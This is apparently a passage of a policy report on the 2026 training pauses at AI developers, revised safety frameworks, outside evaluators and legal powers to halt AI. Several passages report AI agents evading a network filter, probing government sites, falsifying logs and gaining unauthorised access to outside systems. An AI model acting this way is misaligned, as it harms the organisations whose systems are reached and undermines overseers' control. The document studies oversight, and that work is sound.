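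OpenAI's stops reached further into development. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*, and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later. The pause may have improved the model's safeguards, but it did not delay its release for long.

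The September stop was broader and had no end date. The Press Trust of India, drawing on OpenAI's report, traced it to 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. But the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's trigger for a stop is now quite sensitive if one agent's evasion was enough, but much less so if it took months of incidents. If OpenAI had fixed the trigger in advance, the two agencies would not have disagreed about what caused the stop.

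OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because the company had planned a public release for October. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it after the tests described in the table. A newspaper broke the story, so OpenAI was probably not using the decision to advertise its caution.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments (the simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks, and had also halted cyber evaluations by outside parties.

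The two companies therefore held back some training during the same summer. This was the closest the industry came to a coordinated pause, but each company was dealing with its own failures, and neither had made its stop conditional on the other's. Other companies did not visibly wait for them. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, within a week of OpenAI's second training pause. Google had presumably trained the model earlier, so the launch is weak evidence about what it was training in late September.

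Anthropic's November delay postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The company wanted to protect the weights better against theft and improve the model's alignment, and no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Amodei called the extra time very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay gives up half of that lead.

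Outsiders cannot check how much Anthropic gave up by delaying, because it had not published the schedule against which the six weeks were measured. A developer that was waiting for chips could announce the same delay. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but the announcement alone could not rule it out. The announcement also came three weeks after the company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates to 9 November, so the delay did not hold up those models. CNN, in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models. A long pause of that kind would cost the company sales, which customers and investors could see.

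### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into safety levels and required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not yet provide the safeguards for the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that requirement.

The main reason was competition. Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic argues in its new policy that if careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, leaving the others unable to do safety research. Anthropic will therefore not necessarily stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable one. Other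 companies have adopted similar exceptions.

Anthropic also thought the old policy had only partly worked. It had hoped rivals would adopt similar rules and governments would build on them, but reported that only some of this had happened, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did write frameworks. But experts still disagreed about how much risk a given model posed, especially in biology, and a binary trigger works badly when they can't agree whether a model has reached it. A member of Anthropic's board defended the change as a choice not to bind the company in advance, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

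Critics answer that a promise matters most when it becomes hard to keep. thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly before acting on it. But he argues that people had relied on the old promise, and that withdrawing it makes future agreements harder, both among developers and between developers and governments. He reads the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so that outsiders have to trust the company's judgement.

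Anthropic's reasoning is strongest if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing whatever the others do. It is weaker in a stag hunt, where each would rather pause if the others did, because a credible promise to pause would help assure rivals that they could pause too. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the reasoning only argues against an unconditional promise. Anthropic could have replaced its pledge with a binding commitment to pause whenever named rivals verifiably did. In June, Favaro and Clark wrote that they expected the company to behave this way, but that expectation is easier to abandon than a binding commitment would be.

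As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic never broke the rule before repealing it. The company can also amend its remaining rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good scientific grounds for both changes, and a company needs to be able to correct a bad threshold. But each revision makes it harder to judge whether Anthropic has kept to its rules, because the rules change during the year.

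Anthropic's November delay complicates the critics' case, because the company held back alone, with no promise requiring it to, nine months after arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense. The delay is consistent with that argument, since a company can choose a convenient time for a voluntary delay, while a fixed rule may require one at the worst possible time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a general pause but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei expects he would recognise this in time.

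Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI judges Anthropic by its lobbying. Common Dreams (2026) reported his claim that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had supported would have limited the government's ability to block dangerous models unless they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. He thinks this fits a company that wants as little democratic oversight as possible. That support is at least awkward for Amodei, who now wants regulators to be able to block unsafe models.

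### OpenAI releases a model it rates Critical

OpenAI's framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. At High, the company must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before it releases a model. At Critical, it also needs such safeguards during development, because such a model could do great damage if someone stole it or it escaped. Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet the Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

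On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. It designated Astra as having reached the level on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September, first to selected organisations and then to ChatGPT subscribers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers the full cyber capabilities.

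Releasing a Critical model did not in itself break the framework. The rating describes what a model can do, and OpenAI may release a Critical model if safeguards reduce the risk enough. Refusals and restricted access are the right kind of safeguard, but OpenAI decides whether they reduce the risk enough. The stricter-sounding framework of December 2023 had the same weakness, because it barred further development of any model that still scored Critical with safeguards in place but left the scoring to OpenAI.

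It is harder to say that OpenAI kept to its rule on development. The company designated Astra as Critical two days before the release, when it had already done nearly all the development that the rule was supposed to make safe. To its credit, it had tightened its controls more than three weeks earlier because the model might be Critical. But on 20 September an agent in one of its training runs got past a network control, the kind of failure that safeguards during development are meant to prevent. Whichever model the agent was running on, the incident suggests that OpenAI's controls were weaker than a company with a Critical model needs.

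OpenAI probably followed its framework's procedure, but there is reason to doubt that it met the framework's underlying standard. An outside assessor could say more if it had full access and a contract that allowed it to publish.

### Evaluators who can see but not stop

Anthropic has started bringing in the embedded evaluators that it and OpenAI promised in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the team's six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

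Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report on these terms.
2. In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, which they can dispute in public.
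3. The third tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is in this one.

METR's terms are better than many people expected. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. If Anthropic removes something, METR can object publicly but cannot reveal the withheld information. thezvi still thinks the promise "has not entirely survived contact with reality", since full access would put the companies' intellectual property at risk. He has a point about the architecture, because an evaluator who cannot examine how a model is built must take the company's word for some of its properties.

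Six people also cannot read every transcript. Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. If each was in a single transcript, an evaluator who read 1,000 chosen at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding any of them. In practice, evaluators depend on search tools built by the company or on their own software, and an agent that falsifies its logs, as OpenAI's did in July, could make either give wrong results.

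If METR does find something alarming, it can tell managers and publish its conclusions, but Anthropic can carry on training anyway. Amodei had pointed to banking as a model for his evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that his plan omits three things that make bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, the supervisor has a known series of steps to take, from a question to a warning to an order, and the supervisor can ultimately act, for instance by freezing a product. They found no frontier developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

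One proposal would pay supervisors from a fund that all the developers contribute to, and would let the supervisors halt a short, published list of actions, such as a training run above a set amount of computing power. A contract could establish this arrangement before any law did. New York's banks once supervised each other in this way through their clearing house, which could suspend or expel a member that failed an inspection.

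The paper acknowledges that formal power is not enough either. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor with a veto might be just as reluctant to halt a training run worth billions. A company may also show less to an evaluator who can stop its work than to one who can only write a report.

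Outside review is useful even if the reviewer can't stop a company. Under SB 53 and the EU code, regulators rely heavily on what developers tell them, and a critical METR report would give regulators, investors and rival companies firmer evidence.

### Who can say no?

*Who Can Say No?* sets a simple test for any company that claims to have its models under control. Its answer must include:

- a person who owns the decision, not a committee or a job title;
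- the date on which the arrangement came into force, or will;
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge;
- a stop that somebody has used, or has tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

An answer that lacks any of these does not count. The table applies the test to the frameworks and to the stops of 2026.

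| Company | Person | Date | Number | Stop used or tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and chief science officer, with the board and the Trust in some cases | Policy version of 8 July 2026 | Figures on incidents and security fixes, but no known count of changed decisions | Used, by its own account |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or someone he designates; the board can overrule him | Framework of April 2025 | None known | Used, by its own account; the committee's record is confidential |
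| Google DeepMind | Committees | Framework of February 2025 | None known | None known in 2026 |

On a strict reading, all three companies fail the test. Anthropic comes closest, because Amodei announced the November delay under his own name and gave its length and the condition for extending it. But his announcement shows only that the chief executive can say no. The test is harder for the board, the Trust and OpenAI's safety committee, which would have to stop something management wanted to do, and no published case shows any of them doing so.

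Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge to be the most informative count. The numbers Anthropic has published measure other things. It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, which shows effort, but it might have done so without anyone changing a decision about a model. The count of changed decisions would be easy to publish and would reveal little that rivals could use.

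The test measures only whether a company has made its arrangements visible, so a company could pass with a named person who always says yes. The authors accept that a high count of stops may mean either good supervision or careless work earlier on. They also want companies to protect staff who object and to judge decisions by the evidence available at the time, since a named owner could otherwise become a scapegoat. The test is still an attractive first step because a developer can meet most of it alone, without slowing down and so giving a rival an advantage.

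### What a company's own account can prove

The stops show that some restraint is possible under competition. OpenAI and Anthropic each gave up weeks of work in a close race, and OpenAI gave up a planned release. But none of the stops is known to have started because a model crossed a threshold the company had set beforehand. Most came after an incident, and managers decided case by case how much to halt and for how long. That may have been sensible, but it gives outsiders little basis for predicting the next decision.

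The public record is also selective, because a company has good reason to announce a pause and almost none to announce that an executive overruled a warning. Outsiders have examined the summer's incidents, and a scientific panel appointed under the United Nations published a brief on OpenAI's in September. But almost all the evidence about the pauses, including what stopped and whether anything continued under another name, comes from the developers.

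Even a complete and honest record from 2026 would not show whether a developer would hold back while a rival overtook it, or whether it would obey an outsider's order to halt training. The suspension of Fable 5 was the only one of the six stops that a company openly opposed, and that decision belonged to the Commerce Department.

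## Which governments can order a halt, and what would new laws add?

The US Commerce Department's June order cut off access to Fable 5 but left Anthropic free to train new models. Few other authorities could have cut off access, and most can only demand information from a developer or fine it. A fine is weaker than a halt because a company that expects to gain enough from a model can pay and continue. The power to demand information still matters because officials cannot halt work they don't know about.

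**What governments could do to a frontier developer in early December 2026**

| Authority | Halt training | Halt internal use | Halt release | Demand information or fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No clear power | Doubtful | Yes, in the EU | Both |
| US Commerce Department | Not directly | Perhaps, for foreign staff | Yes, for foreign users | Both, under export law |
| California | Only through a court | Only through a court | Only through a court | Both |
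| New York, from 1 January 2027 | No power in the RAISE Act | No power in the RAISE Act | No power in the RAISE Act | Both |
| United Kingdom | No AI-specific power | No AI-specific power | No AI-specific power | Information, if the developer agrees |
| China | Informal pressure | Informal pressure | Yes, for public services | Both |

### Europe can take a model off the market

The European Union has the most fully worked-out power to stop a release. Its AI Act makes the European Commission solely responsible for supervising general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. A case could proceed in five steps:

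1. A panel of independent scientists warns the Commission that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU, or the Commission becomes concerned on its own account. It can then demand documents from the developer.
2. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office consults a board of national representatives and evaluates the model. It may do this to investigate a systemic risk, or because the documents don't show whether the developer has complied. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
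3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers adequate safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
4. Otherwise, under Article 93, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal ends the supply of a model, while a recall also takes it away from people who already have it.
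5. If the developer refuses, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer gets a hearing first, and the EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Article 93 calls the measure a request, but a developer that does not comply can be fined. A company with a turnover of €30 billion would risk a fine of €900 million. It could also challenge the Commission in court, though this would not by itself suspend the Commission's decision. The Act requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission asks a developer to mitigate a systemic risk. For a withdrawal or recall, it requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, so the courts will probably have to decide how much evidence that requires.

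Even a successful order removes a model only from the European market, so the developer can go on selling it elsewhere. If the developer has published the weights, a recall cannot retrieve copies that others have already downloaded.

The bigger gap is models that never reach the market. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on sale. Its preamble adds that developers' duties should not apply to models they use only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. On this reading, the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face break-in would probably have been outside the Commission's reach, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

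Two arguments might get around the exclusion, though both are untested. Once a company sells a model in Europe, its duty to reduce systemic risks extends to risks from the model's development, so the Commission could ask for safeguards inside the company as well. A lawyer could also argue that a model that writes most of a company's code is essential to the products the company sells. Neither argument would clearly let the Commission halt a training run.

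### American states mostly ask for paperwork

California's SB 53 goes further than European law in one respect, by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act gives no official the power to stop a model.

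A company can also satisfy such a law without revealing how it makes its decisions. Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, and thezvi takes this as a sign that developers will submit one account for the law and keep another "for real". Having two documents isn't necessarily deceptive, since a legal filing and a working policy serve different purposes. But a regulator who can penalise only departures from the legal filing can do little to enforce the working policy.

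New York came closer to giving the state some control over releases. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment rewrote the act to largely follow California's law, which has no such ban. New York will be able to fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups it with the California and New York acts as transparency legislation that Anthropic supported.

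Two other California bills from 2025 deal with the people who check AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify models, and developers of certified models would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Losing certification would have exposed a developer to more liability but would not have forced it to stop. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Better auditors would supply better evidence for a halt, but they could not order one.

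### Washington can stop access but has no rules for doing so

No American statute written for AI lets an agency block a model, but the federal government can use other laws, as the Commerce Department did when it applied export controls to Fable 5. The order's literal wording covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, so a similar order might disrupt internal use of models at any company that relies on foreign researchers. Such an order would be poorly suited to stopping training, because American staff could continue.

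Export law also gives a company little chance to object. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A developer can still sue on constitutional grounds, but it can't easily get a judge to review whether the evidence was good enough. The one time the US government openly ordered a stop in 2026, it used a power that has no published standard for AI risk and is subject to very limited court review.

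The government has less power under its testing agreements, which let its staff test AI models before and after release but not block their release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024 with a Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Even so, a government request can be enough to get a company to restrict a release, as when OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6. This influence depends on what the company wants from the government, and it leaves outsiders with no decision to examine.

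On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model during training and use, and prevent unintended hacking;
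- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord covers training as well as release, which most of the state and European rules do only in part. It also includes Musk's company, which was absent from the employees' July statement. But none of the four layers lets an outsider halt anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text provides no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that the Accord is also voluntary. It creates no new legal duties.

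Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to lead a Super Intelligence Force that would follow up on the Accord. The Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the Force will also examine how companies report incidents and how the government could respond better with the authority it already has. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It isn't a regulator, so Clayton can recommend a halt, but another agency would have to find the legal power to order one.

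### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, often before release, but only with the developer's agreement. No British statute written for AI lets ministers halt training or release. This matters most for Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service offered to the public, and providers of services that could influence public opinion must first pass a security assessment. The rules exempt research and other work that a company does not offer to the public, so as written they have much the same gap as Europe's. In practice, Chinese officials rarely need a specific statute to stop a company. In November 2020 they halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due to take place. They could probably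 stop a training run just as abruptly.

### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, seeking a halt under existing law. They want the court to bar each defendant from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). Such an order would cover training and internal use. Each company could also pause knowing that the other four were under the same order, an assurance that companies in a stag hunt lack.

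The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, according to the plaintiffs, these practices include recursive self-improvement and the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). As of 13 November no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

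Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It also lists cases in which models allegedly broke into an Australian government health database, filed a false report with Philadelphia's police and got around a paywall to see Georgia vote data.

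The plaintiffs face several obstacles:

- **Standing.** A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation may qualify if it diverted staff time to counter a threat to its mission, which helps these nonprofits.
- **An unlawful practice.** Hacking is illegal, but no statute plainly forbids training a more capable model. The plaintiffs have to persuade the court that the training itself is a public nuisance or violates state policy on safe AI. The companies will probably answer that California chose disclosure over a ban when it passed SB 53.
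- **The balance of harm.** For an order before trial, the judge weighs the plaintiffs' chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. A possible catastrophe weighs heavily, but the judge has to decide how likely it is, with experts who disagree by factors of a thousand.
- **A bond.** Private plaintiffs who win an order before trial must normally guarantee the defendants' losses, up to an amount that the court sets, in case the order turns out to be wrong. A six-month freeze could cost these companies billions of dollars.
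- **Competence.** California courts can decline to grant relief under this law if it would make them do a regulator's job. To enforce the freeze, the judge would have to decide whether each new model was more capable than the last, perhaps when it was better at biology and worse at programming.

The last obstacle is probably the hardest. A judge could more easily order something narrower, such as barring a developer from running hacking-capable agents without specified controls. If the court granted the whole freeze, the companies could appeal, but an order forbidding conduct generally stays in force during an appeal unless a court suspends it.

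California's own suit may be more promising, though it has only one defendant. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which he described as one of 80 known incidents, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI tested a dangerous product without proper safeguards and misled the public. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem every major developer has found. An attorney general suing under the Unfair Competition Law doesn't have to show that he lost money, and the state doesn't have to post a bond. But if a court restrained OpenAI alone, its rivals could overtake it.

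### What the new proposals would add

The main American proposals differ in how much discretion they give to whoever decides.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | What they could stop | Appeal or other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Government, after tests by a qualified third party | Tests for four kinds of risk | Release, including of a model already on sale | Protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions |
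| Amodei, November | Government, with licensed testers | Tests, risk assessments and embedded evaluators | Training, internal use and release | A "well-defined administrative process" |
| Sanders and Casar | Congress | A general judgement that the technology is too dangerous | Advanced development for now, superintelligence permanently | Congress can change the law, and courts can interpret it |
| AI Futures Project | Government sets limits and auditors check them | Use of chips, age of models, or estimates of risk | Work that improves frontier models | Auditors hear appeals over what researchers must publish |

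#### From testing aeroplanes to blocking training

In June, Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough and that the government should regulate frontier models as it regulates aeroplanes. Under his proposal, developers would have to submit for testing any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release.

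He limited the power to these four risks because he worried that officials might misuse it. A government that could block a model for any reason might punish a company for its politics, or for how its chatbot answers questions about the president. A short list makes this harder, but "loss of control" is a broad phrase, and an official who wanted a pretext could probably find one in a long test report.

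The comparison with aeroplanes fits release better than it fits development. An aeroplane is mainly a danger to the public when it flies, so an inspector can protect passengers by grounding it. A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did a month after Amodei's essay. His November proposal covers this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

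1. Developers assess the risk each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a new model can help to build its successors.
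5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that under the fifth principle, the government could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This gives developers a reason to invest in safety, since they could keep advancing as long as their safety work kept up. But a regulator would need to measure safeguards as well as capabilities, and safeguards are harder to measure because a test can only show which attacks have failed so far.

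Blocking a training run also requires a different kind of evidence from blocking a release, because the model doesn't exist yet and can't be tested. A regulator would have to predict what the model could do from the developer's risk assessment, the size of the planned run and tests of earlier models. If the regulator waited for results from partway through the run, it would know more, but the model might already be dangerous.

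Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think this problem is reason to reject case-by-case approval altogether. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies could continue dangerously with official approval. The objection is strong if a developer only has to pass a test, but weaker if it has to show that the risk is low, because a regulator who couldn't tell would then have to refuse. Amodei's phrase "unacceptable risk" could support either rule, so legislators would have to specify one in the statute.

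The statute would also have to specify what happens during an appeal. Suppose a court takes a year to review a decision to block a model. If the block stays in force, the company may lose its lead permanently, even if it wins the appeal. If the court suspends the block, the public bears the risk for a year, even if the regulator was right. A tribunal with technical staff and a deadline of, say, 30 days would reduce both risks. Amodei's demand for a clear process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" seems to be a response to the Fable 5 order, which gave Anthropic no such process.

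He wants federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm even when they follow the rules. thezvi agrees with both points but asks how the audits would be enforced. He doubts that a legal requirement for risk reports could stop a reluctant developer from gaming them. Embedded evaluators would help, since they can compare a report with what they see inside the company.

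By contrast, the draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists backed in October included a test of imminent catastrophic harm and would have overridden some state AI laws. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon in a year's time might not meet that test, because the harm is serious but not imminent. If Congress passed the October draft without the November principles, governments could end up with less power than they have now.

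#### A ban written by Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would give officials much less discretion. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulation is in place.

The pause would reverse who gains from delay. At present, companies can keep working while Congress argues, so opponents of regulation only have to block a law. Under the bill, companies would need Congress to pass a law before they could resume, which would give them a strong reason to help write it. But people who want no advanced AI at all could then extend the pause indefinitely by blocking every proposal for regulation. Companies could also be kept waiting if a divided Congress couldn't agree on what counts as "comprehensive" regulation.

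It is hard to define what the permanent ban would cover. AI already surpasses people at some intellectual tasks and fails at others, so a court or agency would have to decide how many tasks a system must surpass people at before the ban applies. It would also have to judge a system before anyone had built it, when its abilities are hard to predict. An executive order that Trump signed on 29 September tells federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", so Congress would need to make clear that the ban does not cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

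Still, the bill has one advantage over licensing, since a ban makes lawmakers say where development should end. A regulator who approves models one at a time may let through a series of small steps that nobody would have accepted as a single large one.

#### Four ways to slow down one country

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, offers the most detailed plan for pacing it. Its *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, starting with the simplest.

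The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Companies would keep earning revenue, and auditors would only need to check that the computing power was being used this way. The project sees this as a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are ready.

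In the second option, companies would have to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to customers and 25 per cent to safety research. A developer with 100,000 chips would have at most 5,000 left for making its models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with some exceptions, to discourage them from relabelling other work as safety. A company could still use its safety chips to improve its models, but its rivals would see what it learned. The project suggests starting with a safety share of only 5 per cent, because the rule might fail. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customers' data, since ordinary use could otherwise supply training material.

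The third option would let developers use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. The public would then often get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. This option is an alternative to the second. It would constrain developers most when progress is fast, so people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to oppose it. Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research. It is unclear, for example, whether an engineer who asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet of experimental results is using it for AI research.

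The fourth, which the project thinks would be best if done well, is a limit on risk itself. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's risk over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. In the project's example, each company may run a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. If three companies did so for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. The project assumes in this example that an unrestrained race would carry a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

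The paper accepts that this 1 per cent limit is enormously high. The US aviation regulator allows only a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Someone who accepts the paper's figures might reasonably conclude that no domestic rule is enough and that an international halt is needed. Someone who thinks the risk is a hundred times lower would find the limit irrelevant, because no company would reach it.

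Because the highest estimate dominates an average, one pessimistic assessor could force a company to cut back. The government could also change the result by choosing different assessors. The project recognises that this option is the most vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government, whereas a limit on computing power applies to every company equally.

All the proposals involve that trade-off. A simple rule on chips or the age of models is hard to bend, but it may slow safe work and miss a dangerous shortcut. Risk assessment can respond to what a particular company is doing, but it is only as good as the assessors. Starting with the simpler rules, as the project recommends, seems sensible because risk estimates are still so imprecise.

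### The administration's case against slowing down

The Trump administration rejects most of this. In its view, the greatest danger is that China takes the lead while American companies wait for permission. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). The White House's proposed policy framework calls for no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*). When the Accord was signed, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

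David Sacks, who formerly led AI policy at the White House, objects to pre-release approval on practical grounds. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He points out that regulators take years to approve aircraft and medicines, and says China would win in the meantime. He also accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

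A testing agency with too few experts could create a queue that holds up models for months for no good reason. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and evaluators already working inside them could do much of the testing during development. The Commerce Department lifted its order on Fable 5 in 18 days, which shows that a government decision about a model need not take years, though not that the review was any good.

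The argument about China gets stronger the longer the delay lasts. If American developers are a year ahead, they would lose a quarter of their lead in a three-month slowdown and could lose all of it in an indefinite pause. Amodei would use export controls and better security to protect the lead. The AI Futures Project adds that Chinese companies learn from American models, partly by training on their output and partly by theft, so slower American progress would slow China too. China would probably slow less, because its developers also make advances of their own.

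Sacks's charge of self-interest is harder to dismiss. A company that can pay hundreds of safety staff will find licensing easier than a new competitor would. A threshold based on computing power would exempt small companies at first, but they would cross it just as they became serious rivals.

The administration's record weakens its argument against government approval. It blocked Fable 5 without an agreed test, and its commerce secretary later spoke of approving the model. Companies therefore already risk a government veto. A licensing law would add delay, but it would also specify what evidence they need and where they can appeal.

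### What the new Congress could pass

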